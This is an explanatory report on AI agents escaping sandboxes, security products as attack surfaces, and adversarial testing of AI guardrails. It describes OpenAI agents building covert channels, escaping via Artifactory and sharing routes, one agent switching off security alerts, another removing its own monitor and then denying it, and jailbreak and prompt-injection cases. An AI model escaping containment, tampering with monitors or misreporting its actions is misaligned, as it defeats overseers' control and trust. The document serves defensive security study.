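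The agents also built a covert channel of the type that Lampson had described. Two agents ran in separate VMs on the same processor, with no network connection or shared writable files. They communicated through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data. One agent changed the cache's contents, and the other detected these changes by measuring how long its own data took to load.

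OpenAI's tests show that agents can build such a channel when asked, but not that they would do so unprompted. Tom's Hardware reports that in most of the tests, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a method, and that most of the channels were slow and hard to use. Researchers had already demonstrated a channel of this kind between two of Amazon's cloud VMs in 2017, and theirs was fast enough for a remote login session. A covert channel also needs the programs at both ends to cooperate, so an agent can't use one to read secrets from a program that doesn't.

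OpenAI's search also found a flaw in Brotli, a Google compression library that many web servers use. The flaw, CVE-2026-111497, has a severity score of 9.2 and could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Developers have released patches for Brotli and for several programs that include it, such as Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and Envoy, which directs traffic between services. Heartbleed also affected many products because they relied on one faulty library. If a sandbox depends on a program like Envoy to filter its traffic, its trusted computing base includes the compression library inside that program, though few people would think of that library as a security component.

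ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This claim is narrower than saying they found no route at all. The claim also depends on people or automatic controls responding to the monitors in time, which didn't happen in September. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all of the fixes.

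OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it would train them and run most of its evaluations without live internet access. The models practise on an "offline world" of saved web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the policy will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards. Anthropic had cut internet access for all its internal evaluations about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to Clubic.

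This removes many deputies but doesn't completely isolate the models. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff need some outside connections to run and monitor the experiments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said complete isolation would practically require research teams to move into the data centres.

Clubic also reports two incidents from early October in which monitoring failed Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. During ordinary programming tasks, one OpenAI agent switched off alerts to the security team, and another removed its own monitoring component and then denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards, but a monitor isn't tamper-proof if the agent it monitors can edit it for any reason.

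### How much a leaky sandbox still helps

Sandboxes are still worth using despite these failures, because they force an attacker to find more flaws and can limit the harm even after part of the sandbox has failed. On 9 July, an OpenAI agent that had gained full control of the VM around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked it. It got out only by also exploiting Artifactory. Hugging Face's systems denied a GPT-5.6 agent access to some of the cluster's secrets, even though the agent had a valid credential for one machine. Agents also took over a customer's container at the cloud company Modal, but didn't break through the isolation between that container and the rest of Modal's platform.

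Extra barriers help most when they fail independently. If three barriers each stop 90 percent of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But this calculation doesn't apply when the barriers depend on the same service. OpenAI's separate sandboxes and its network controls both allowed traffic to Artifactory, so flaws in that program let agents communicate with one another and reach the internet. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has since rearranged its network so that taking over one workload isn't enough to reach the internet or OpenAI's internal networks.

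Large numbers of agents weaken the argument too. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86 percent.

If an agent that escapes can tell the others how it got out, as OpenAI's agents did, the others don't have to find the flaw themselves. So a sandbox that would stop nearly every individual attacker may be inadequate for a test that launches tens of thousands of persistent agents. It can still work well for a developer who runs one coding agent and watches what it does.

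Stronger isolation also adds expense and slows work. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Sandbox designers face the same pressure on a smaller scale whenever users complain that a blocked connection has stopped their work.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

To calculate how often agents escape, we would need to know how many ran, how many tried to get out and how many succeeded. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports all three numbers, though METR's figures come closest. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and about 1,200 joined the message board. If there were at least 20,000 agents, that is 6 percent or less. But joining the board wasn't the same as escaping, and many agents used a route that others had already found.

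The test conditions also made escape attempts more likely. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, given some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and unintentionally set some tasks that may have been impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An escape rate from this experiment wouldn't apply to agents that summarise documents or fix ordinary bugs.

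Published reports are a poor guide to how often sandboxes fail. Companies don't announce the millions of runs in which nothing happened, which makes escapes look more common than they are, but some escapes may also go unnoticed. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, and might have taken longer if Hugging Face hadn't announced the break-in.

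### What the agent did and what the fault allowed

An escape by an AI agent involves a fault in the sandbox and a reason for the agent to use it. In several cases, the reason was that people had given the agent the task of getting out. News reports often confuse the fault with the reason, so every case sounds like an AI system trying to break free.

| Case | Fault | Where the aim of crossing the boundary came from |
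|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Kernel flaw and a shared disk | Researchers giving a demonstration |
| Vercel Sandbox | Approved server that could pass data on | Researchers giving a demonstration |
| Irregular's test | Internet connection left open | Nobody; the models had instructions to attack a fictional target |
| Public chatbot, September | DNS service that forwarded queries | The agent's attempt to finish another task |
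| Hugging Face | Flaws in a permitted service and shared credentials | The agents' attempts to pass a test by cheating |
| OpenAI's containment tests | Several kinds | OpenAI's instructions |

Training can encourage such behaviour. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around the limits of its environment. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. It was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely in later tasks. OpenAI's review found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model.

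Instructions can make agents much less likely to compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave its agents the instructions and supporting software used in the customer version of Codex, and this tendency fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. However, the result comes from OpenAI's own tests of a situation it already knew to look for.

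But the fault remains even if the agent behaves better. A criminal who controls an agent won't tell it to stay within bounds, and a well-behaved agent may read a web page or document that contains an attacker's instructions. Fixing the fault in Artifactory stops both agents from using it, and also protects JFrog's other customers, who may never have run an AI agent.

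## Security products as a way in

OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes through a program that staff had approved. Most companies approve many such programs, and some of the most powerful are the products they buy to keep attackers out. Four kinds of security product stand out.

| Product | What an attacker can send it | What control of it usually gives |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus program | Any file that reaches the computer | Full control of that computer |
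| Firewall | Traffic from the internet | A position between the internet and the internal network |
| Remote-access gateway | Connections and login attempts | A route to machines inside the network |
| Privilege manager | Requests for administrator access | Administrators' accounts and sessions |

All four have to read data that an attacker may have written, and they need high privileges to do their jobs. They therefore belong to the trusted computing base of the network they protect. Large organisations also run their antivirus from a central server, which is an even better target because an attacker who controls it may be able to take over every computer it manages. Code White's *Compromised by Endpoint Protection* (2015) describes several flaws in Symantec's management server that together let an attacker run commands on it without logging in.

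Memelli (2014), in *Symantec Endpoint Protection 0day*, reports that in one penetration test, the antivirus product that was supposed to protect the client "was the reason for its compromise".

### Ormandy's analyses of Sophos

Much of the early public evidence came from Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher who studied Sophos's antivirus program in his own name. For *Sophail* (2011), he worked out the program's design without access to its source code. Before deciding whether a file was safe, the program might run part of it in an emulator (an imitation of a PC's processor), run its scripts in a JavaScript interpreter that was no longer maintained, or unpack it with one of its many decompression routines.

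Some of this code put users at risk for little benefit. Several of the unpacking routines handled formats from the 1990s or earlier. Another piece of code looked for a Windows system call by its number, but its author hadn't realised that the numbers change between versions, so it worked on only one release of Windows Server. Ormandy argued that buyers should weigh how far an antivirus program frees users from deciding what to trust against how much attack surface it adds. His paper examines the attack surface much more closely than the benefit to users, since a list of design faults can't show how many viruses the program caught.

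*Sophos Antivirus Review* (Ormandy, 2011) reports that Sophos promised changes in its next major release, including a proper way to authenticate the program's data and a new design for its protection against buffer overflows.

A year later, Ormandy's second paper, *Sophail* (2012), demonstrated working attacks on this attack surface. Sophos's software paused every attempt to read or write a file until its scanner approved it. The scanner had full control of the computer and ran without a sandbox. An attacker could reach it by getting any file onto the disk, for instance by sending an email that the victim never opened. A browser's sandbox didn't help, because the scanner read the browser's saved files outside that sandbox.

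One of the flaws resembled Heartbleed. When the scanner opened an encrypted PDF, it read the length of the encryption key from the document, but it had set aside only five bytes for the key. A longer key overwrote the memory past those five bytes. A stack canary might have reduced the flaw to a crash, but Sophos hadn't used one. Ormandy used the flaw to take full control of a Mac. He also doubted that the code had ever decrypted a real document.

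The product also made other software easier to attack. Its buffer-overflow protection loaded the same module at a fixed address in most Windows programs. This gave attackers code at a known location, which defeated address randomisation. CERT Coordination Center's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) lists this fault and another that effectively disabled Internet Explorer's sandbox. A Sophos product manager told Ormandy that the company had left randomisation out of the module "for performance reasons". Sophos later said this was a misunderstanding and didn't represent its security team's position.

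Ormandy published a dated record of how Sophos responded. The company first estimated that correcting the permissions on one folder would take six months, then cut the estimate to two. He sent Sophos the remaining flaws on 10 September 2012. Its engineers reproduced them within three days but couldn't fix them all in one release, so they asked him which to fix first. iTnews' *Multiple critical flaws flagged in Sophos* gives 22 October and 5 November as the dates of the main fixes. eWeek's *Security Researcher Finds Critical Flaws in Sophos Anti-Virus Engine* reports that Sophos thanked Ormandy and planned further fixes for 28 November.

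Ormandy concluded that Sophos had good intentions but was "clearly ill-equipped" to handle reports from one cooperative researcher. But eight weeks was within the 60 days that Google's standing recommendation allowed for fixing critical flaws, according to Krebs on Security (2013). Sophos also told Silicon UK that it had seen no attacks using the flaws.

Customers of other companies that used Sophos's scanning engine had to wait a little longer for a fix. Sophos licensed the engine to makers of network equipment, including Cisco, which used it in products that filter email and web traffic. Cisco had a corrected engine ready on 13 November, eight days after Ormandy published his paper, and had no workaround to offer before then (Cisco, 2012).

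### The same problems at Symantec

In 2016 Ormandy found similar faults in products from Symantec, which also owned the Norton brand. *How to Compromise the Enterprise Endpoint* (Ormandy, 2016) explains that Symantec used one scanning engine throughout its range, so a flaw in the engine affected everything from home computers to company mail servers. Here too, an attacker only had to send an email. A worm could have used such a flaw to spread by itself, as WannaCry did a year later with a flaw in Windows.

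Many programs come compressed, so a scanner has to unpack them before it can look for known viruses. The unpacking code is complicated, and it handles files that attackers may have written. On Windows, Symantec ran this code inside the kernel, so a bug that might otherwise have given an attacker control of one process could corrupt the kernel's memory.

Symantec's engine also included open-source code for opening archives, which the company hadn't updated for at least seven years. Dozens of publicly known vulnerabilities in that code affected Symantec's products, and some already had public exploits. An attacker wouldn't have needed Ormandy's skill to find those flaws. Symantec's customers may have patched everything they knew they had installed and still had vulnerable code on every machine.

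Ormandy thanked Symantec for fixing the problems quickly, and eWeek notes that the company issued its advisory on the day he published. But some of the products couldn't update themselves. Riden (2016) reports in *Symantec endpoint protection. Update now!* that Symantec advised all its customers to update immediately.

Ormandy and his colleagues had described comparable flaws in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye, so the problem wasn't limited to two careless companies. Ormandy recommended that vendors run their unpacking code in a sandbox so the scanner could read hostile files without giving them a direct route to the whole computer.

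### How often attackers use these flaws

Attackers do exploit flaws in security products, as Ormandy showed they could. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's latest annual review, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. Of these, 21 (23 percent) were in security and networking products. Less than 10 percent were in browsers, which far more people use.

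Spies seem particularly interested in these products. Just over half of the zero-days that Google could attribute to state espionage groups targeted an edge device or security appliance. An *edge device*, such as a firewall or remote-access gateway, sits where an organisation's network meets the internet.

Google linked 14 of the year's zero-days to edge devices but thinks the true number is higher. Companies usually monitor their laptops and servers with *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, but most edge devices can't run it. EDR records what programs do and raises an alarm if they behave suspiciously. Without it, an intruder on a firewall may go unnoticed longer than one on an office computer, and investigators have less evidence afterwards.

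VulnCheck's list covers older flaws as well as zero-days. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that 68 of the nearly 500 flaws on the list for the first half of 2026, about 14 percent, were in network edge devices. These devices ranked second, behind content management systems (163) and ahead of operating systems (44).

Both categories include ordinary routers and similar equipment, so neither percentage applies to security products alone. The counts also don't show how risky each installed device is. Calculating that would require dividing the number of devices attackers broke into by the number in use, and a list of flaws contains neither number.

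Many of the mistakes are simple. Charrier and colleagues often found missing checks on input or user permissions. *Command injection* was also common. It works like SQL injection, except that the attacker's text becomes part of an instruction to the operating system. Because these exploits don't depend on the layout of memory, they tend to be reliable, and memory tagging or a switch to Rust wouldn't stop them.

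### The BeyondTrust flaw

CVE-2026-1731 was a command injection flaw that attackers could use without logging in. It affected two BeyondTrust products: Remote Support, which support staff use to control other people's computers remotely, and Privileged Remote Access, which manages administrators' connections to important systems.

The AI agent from the security company Hacktron found the flaw on 31 January 2026, according to Intel 471. It used *variant analysis*, which searches for code that resembles a known flaw. *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust*, Hacktron's own account by Jaiswal and Pedhapati, says that BeyondTrust confirmed the flaw the same day and patched the servers it ran for its cloud customers within two days.

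Customers who ran their own servers had to install the patch themselves unless they had turned on automatic updates. Hacktron found about 11,000 BeyondTrust systems open to the internet, and about 8,500 of them belonged to these customers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January | Hacktron's agent found the flaw, and Hacktron reported it |
| 2 February | BeyondTrust patched its cloud customers' servers |
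| 6 February | BeyondTrust and Hacktron announced the flaw |
| 10 February | A proof of concept became public, and attacks began within 24 hours |
| 13 February | CISA listed the flaw and gave federal agencies until 16 February to fix it |

Hacktron had withheld the technical details to give customers time to patch, but someone else published a proof of concept after four days. Briefly's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Attacks* reports that criminals later used the flaw to deploy ransomware. Help Net Security's *Hackers probe, exploit newly patched BeyondTrust RCE flaw (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026) adds that attackers looked for BeyondTrust servers on unusual network ports, where some companies put them to make them harder to find. On some servers, intruders tried to install SimpleHelp, another remote-access tool, which could have let them return after the owner patched the flaw.

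The case can support opposite conclusions about AI research agents. Hacktron's agent gave BeyondTrust a chance to fix the flaw before the public knew of it, and cloud customers had the patch more than a week before the first reported attacks. But the announcement also showed attackers where to look, and thousands of other customers may not have been ready. Whether those customers were worse off overall depends on how soon attackers would have found the flaw on their own.

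Attackers may already have found the flaw. PUPUWEB, a little-known website, reports that BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity on one customer's device in late January. If an attacker caused that activity by using this flaw, it was already a zero-day when Hacktron reported it, but PUPUWEB's report needs better support. Attackers certainly found an earlier BeyondTrust flaw before the company did. Help Net Security reports that hackers linked to China used that zero-day, in Remote Support, to break into the US Treasury in late 2024.

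### The CrowdStrike outage

Protective software can do great harm without an attacker. CrowdStrike's Falcon, an EDR product, runs partly in the kernel on Windows. The company regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour, and on 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed computers all over the world.

According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the new file required Falcon to examine 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the 21st from memory beyond the end of the list, which it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Earlier files hadn't used the 21st value, so the mistake had stayed hidden. A program that should have rejected faulty files also had a mistake in it and accepted this one.

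The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then, less than 1 percent of the total. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so administrators had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

Dullien recommends stopping a corrupted program, which is usually sensible for a browser or a mail program. But when the fault is in the kernel, stopping takes down the whole computer, and a hospital may care more about keeping its computers running than about the attack Falcon was meant to detect.

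The outage also complicates the demand for faster updates. Krebs on Security argued in 2013 that makers of security products should fix flaws faster than other companies, while accepting that widely used products need more testing. CrowdStrike sent its file to all its Windows customers at once because new attacks spread quickly. If it had first sent the file to 1 percent of the machines that crashed and then waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since begun to release such files in stages, so some customers now wait longer for protection.

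The outage does not appear on any list of exploited vulnerabilities because it involved no exploit. A buyer who judged security products by those lists would miss one of the most damaging failures of such a product.

### Whether the products do more good than harm

The obvious objection to this evidence is that security products also stop attacks. In the PaperCut campaign, a web application firewall blocked at least one break-in. Lists of exploited flaws include attacks that came through a product but omit those it prevented.

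Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies without a gateway suffer a break-in each year. After all 1,000 install one, 20 still suffer break-ins of the old kind, and attackers get into another 5 through the gateway itself. The gateway was worth having because the total fell from 50 to 25, but a list of exploited flaws would include only the flaw in the gateway, not the break-ins it prevented. If attackers had got into 35 companies through the gateway instead of 5, the total would have risen to 55. Investigators can sometimes count the break-ins through a gateway, but to judge whether it helped, they also need to know how many companies would have been broken into without it.

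Whether to remove a security product also depends on the alternative. A company whose staff work from home would have to replace its remote-access gateway with another product or expose its internal machines directly, and either could be worse. Antivirus programs are easier to do without on some machines, such as a server that runs a few known programs and never opens email. In 2012 Ormandy advised keeping Sophos's products off high-value networks, which is more defensible than removing antivirus programs everywhere.

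A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. An organisation that already planned to install a new product could choose at random which offices got it first, then compare break-ins, outages and repair costs between offices with and without it until every office had it. Serious break-ins are rare, so many organisations would have to take part. They would also have to monitor the product from outside to count intrusions that began in it, because an attacker who controls the product may be able to alter its logs.

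Insurers could provide weaker evidence sooner, because they know which customers have made claims and often ask which security products they use. But large companies buy more of these products and also attract more attackers, so a simple comparison could make a useful product look harmful. Insurers would have to compare companies of similar size in the same industry, preferably before and after they bought the product. Even then, several years of data might not include an event like the CrowdStrike outage, so a fair estimate would have to add the cost of such rare failures separately.

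## AI guardrails under adversarial testing

An AI guardrail, like an antivirus scanner, has to read material that an attacker may have written. Many guardrails are language models, and nobody can predict how a language model will respond to every possible text. Developers therefore test guardrails by paying people to attack them and counting how many attacks succeed.

### Four types of guardrail

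Developers often use several of these guardrails together:

- *Refusal training* changes the model itself. The developer trains it on examples until it declines certain requests, such as requests for help with making a nerve agent.
- *Classifiers* are separate, usually smaller models that sort text into allowed and forbidden. An input classifier reads the user's request. An output classifier reads the answer, sometimes while the main model is still writing it.
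- A *judge* is a second language model with written instructions. It might decide, for instance, whether an agent's next action fits what the user asked for.
- A *permission check* is ordinary code that allows or blocks actions by fixed rules. It might let an agent read a calendar but never send email outside the company.

A permission check is predictable, but it can't determine whether an essay on chemistry is dangerous. That depends on the meaning of the text, which refusal training, classifiers and judges can respond to. However, these rely on what a model has learned and offer no guarantee.

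### Software flaws and learned boundaries

A guardrail can fail because of an ordinary programming mistake. In an early test of Anthropic's classifiers, one tester seemed to have beaten them completely. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, traced this to an error in the surrounding software. The output classifier worked, but the system kept sending an answer for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged it. A programmer could find the faulty code, fix it and check that answers now stopped on time.

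Developers can't fix an error in a learned boundary by correcting a faulty line of code. A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a dangerous answer scores 0.3, the system lets the answer through even though no line of code is wrong. The classifier calculates the score from a huge number of values set during training, and no specification lists the correct score for every text. The developer can lower the threshold, but this also blocks more harmless text. Retraining the classifier on similar examples may fix this error, but it can also change the scores of other texts unpredictably.

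### Whether jailbreaks and prompt injections are vulnerabilities

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets past an AI model's guardrails and makes the model produce something they should prevent. A *universal jailbreak* is a method that does this for the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person would need reliable, detailed help with many steps to make a dangerous weapon.

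In a *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits the way an application mixes its developer's instructions with somebody else's text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the employer's AI system to approve it. The applicant has no access to the employer's system and only has to write something that the system will read.

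Other guidance from the NCSC uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any input that a user designs to make a model behave in an unintended way, which would include jailbreaks. The narrower meaning is more useful because it distinguishes jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, from attacks where the user is often the victim.

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as something that lets somebody violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A prompt injection that makes an email assistant send private messages to a stranger clearly violates such a policy. The vulnerability is in the application, because it lets a model that reads strangers' text send mail, and another application could use the same model safely.

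Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A rule against helping people make chemical weapons can reasonably be called a security policy, but a rule against rude poems is more like a style guideline. Reviewers can also disagree about whether an answer breaks a rule. A universal jailbreak is repeatable, as an exploit should be, but nobody can identify the fault it exploits.

AI researchers also use "vulnerability" differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) classifies an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. In ordinary security terms, such an attack is closer to an exploit. One weakness may allow many such attacks, so the number of high-risk vulnerabilities doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

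### Why a judge can share the model's weakness

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a *parameterised query*, which sends the database the command and the untrusted text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. David C worries that security professionals expect a similar cure for prompt injection. But a language model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted text as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Training the model to favour the developer's instructions and marking where the untrusted text begins make the model less likely to follow instructions in that text, but don't guarantee that it won't.

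David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler was also a confused deputy, but its designers could have fixed it by tying each permission to a file. David C argues that there is no equivalent fix for a language model.

A judge that checks documents for attacks has the same problem, because it must read each document in a prompt that also contains the developer's instructions. Text that misleads the main model may also mislead the judge, especially if both are versions of the same model. A developer can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the user's request and the agent's proposed action. The attacker can then influence the judge only through that action, but the judge has less information.

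The NCSC argument shows that developers can't promise that prompt injection will never work. It doesn't show how often attacks will succeed against a well-trained model, and a small failure rate may be acceptable if the model can do little harm. David C allows for this, advising developers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools and warning that they may need to do without a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

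David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading email from strangers could then use only the tools that strangers may use. Developers should also record failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. David C puts its peak at around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Safer defaults made such attacks rare only after about a decade of break-ins. David C fears that companies will repeat this history by adding language models to most applications before designing for prompt injection.

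### What a second filter adds

Guardrails in a row, like the barriers around a sandbox, help most when they fail independently. Suppose two filters each miss 2 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percent.

Now suppose the filters are similar models with similar training, and the second misses half of what gets past the first. The share becomes

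0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

Each filter still misses 2 percent of attacks on its own, but together they let through 25 times as many as the first calculation predicted. A developer who tested the filters separately wouldn't discover this.

A miss rate of 1 percent sounds low, but over 300 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

With a miss rate of 0.04 percent, it would be about 11 percent. Real tries aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this, and one who keeps repeating nearly the same request will do worse.

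Banning users can help more than slightly improving the filter. If the company closes an account after ten blocked attacks, an attacker has less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding with that account at the 1 percent miss rate. But an attacker who can open 30 accounts again gets 300 tries.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding filters to a model, using a sample of prompts that people had written to attack their system.

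| Guardrails in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The input classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that had beaten refusal training, and the output classifier let through about one in four of the remaining attacks. Even without guardrails, only 16 percent of the attacks succeeded, probably because the attackers had changed many of the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

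These figures describe attacks that people had already written. Researchers found in 2025 that attackers can defeat many published defences by adapting to them. *CARI* (2026) warns that defences that stop a fixed set of attacks may still be possible to bypass.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list might permit explanations of school chemistry but forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers. The developers vary these examples, for instance by translating them, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

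The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier updates its score after every token of the answer, so the system can stop an answer partway through, although the user will already have seen the text up to that point.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When graders required about the same detail as the unguarded model's answers, the best tester had six qualifying answers across all their reports.

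The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it wasn't a practical product. Sharma and colleagues first aimed to make it robust, then reduced the refusals in a later version.

They also give a simple model of how much a partial jailbreak helps. If a project has many steps and an attacker has a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all the answers soon becomes small. For ten steps it is

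0.6^10 ≈ 0.6 percent.

This calculation probably overstates how well the guardrail works. An attacker might already know the missing answers or find them in a library, and some steps may hardly need an answer. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration.

The revised version, which used smaller classifiers, reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which was too few to rule out chance. It also required 23.7 percent more computation. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals of harmless chemistry questions, so students and chemists would have been inconvenienced more than the average user.

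The unguarded model failed against 86 percent of these attacks, compared with about 14 percent in the human attack sample, largely because Sharma and colleagues had removed generated attacks that didn't work even on a model without safety training. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacks.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week. The 339 participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company estimates that participants spent 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Somebody who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it, and other attackers then don't have to start from scratch, so even a rare success can matter a great deal.

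The public test was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in response to attacks.

The graders in these tests were language models too, and they had faults of their own. Sharma and colleagues think many of the best results in the first test came from exploiting the grading system instead of getting useful information past the classifiers. In the public test, the grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions. Anthropic calculated that fixing the grader's errors would have changed 0.26 percent of the results.

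### The second version of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that the earlier system could miss harm visible only to someone who read both the request and the answer, because it judged them separately. They replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. This made attacks harder but required 50% more computation.

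A cheaper classifier, added to save money, reads every exchange first and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The cheaper classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

The first stage of the final system is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already calculates internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of real traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

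| System | Added computing cost (earlier system = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The probe also addressed the problem of shared failures. On human-written attacks, its scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe used much less compute. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of examples, so the advantage probably came from using different information.

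The extra computation has fallen sharply, to about 1 percent for the final system, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87 percent, based on a new rate of 0.05 percent and the 0.38 percent from 2025. The fall is only about a third when the new rate is compared with that of the earlier system that Cunningham and colleagues measured. The new rate counts every request that the system would have refused, so it may include some correct refusals.

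The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker. If it were no better than the earlier system, testers would have found about four high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still have had roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers in the paid programme had also failed to find one for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system with a lot of effort and some automated tools. One group's failure is therefore limited evidence about what a more skilled group could do.

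### Government tests of OpenAI's guardrails

Outside testers can do more if the company shows them how its guardrails work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. AISI began these tests in May 2025. OpenAI gave it prototypes, internal policy guidance and models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also let AISI read the reasoning that its monitoring models wrote before reaching a decision, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

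AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. The fixes addressed both software flaws and weaknesses in learned boundaries. Some configurations let harmful material enter or leave without moderation, and OpenAI could correct those settings directly. For other problems, it had to train its classifiers further. It also corrected mistakes in how it enforced its policies.

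The two teams met about once a week, and AISI retested the guardrails after OpenAI changed them. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many alarms. OpenAI expects that a real attacker would be banned before finishing such an attack. This is plausible for someone with one account. But AISI tested with bans switched off, so its tests couldn't show how well bans work against someone with many accounts.

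OpenAI says UK AISI thinks the protections became substantially stronger. OpenAI's account doesn't give attack success rates before and after the changes, or figures for false refusals or cost, so readers can't compare the improvement with Anthropic's. NIST, the US standards agency, also mentions "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' own posts. AISI says its work is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

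CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and found two ordinary software flaws. Like many experts before them, its testers first thought the flaws were unexploitable because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses hostile text to take over an agent's actions. The exploit chain worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

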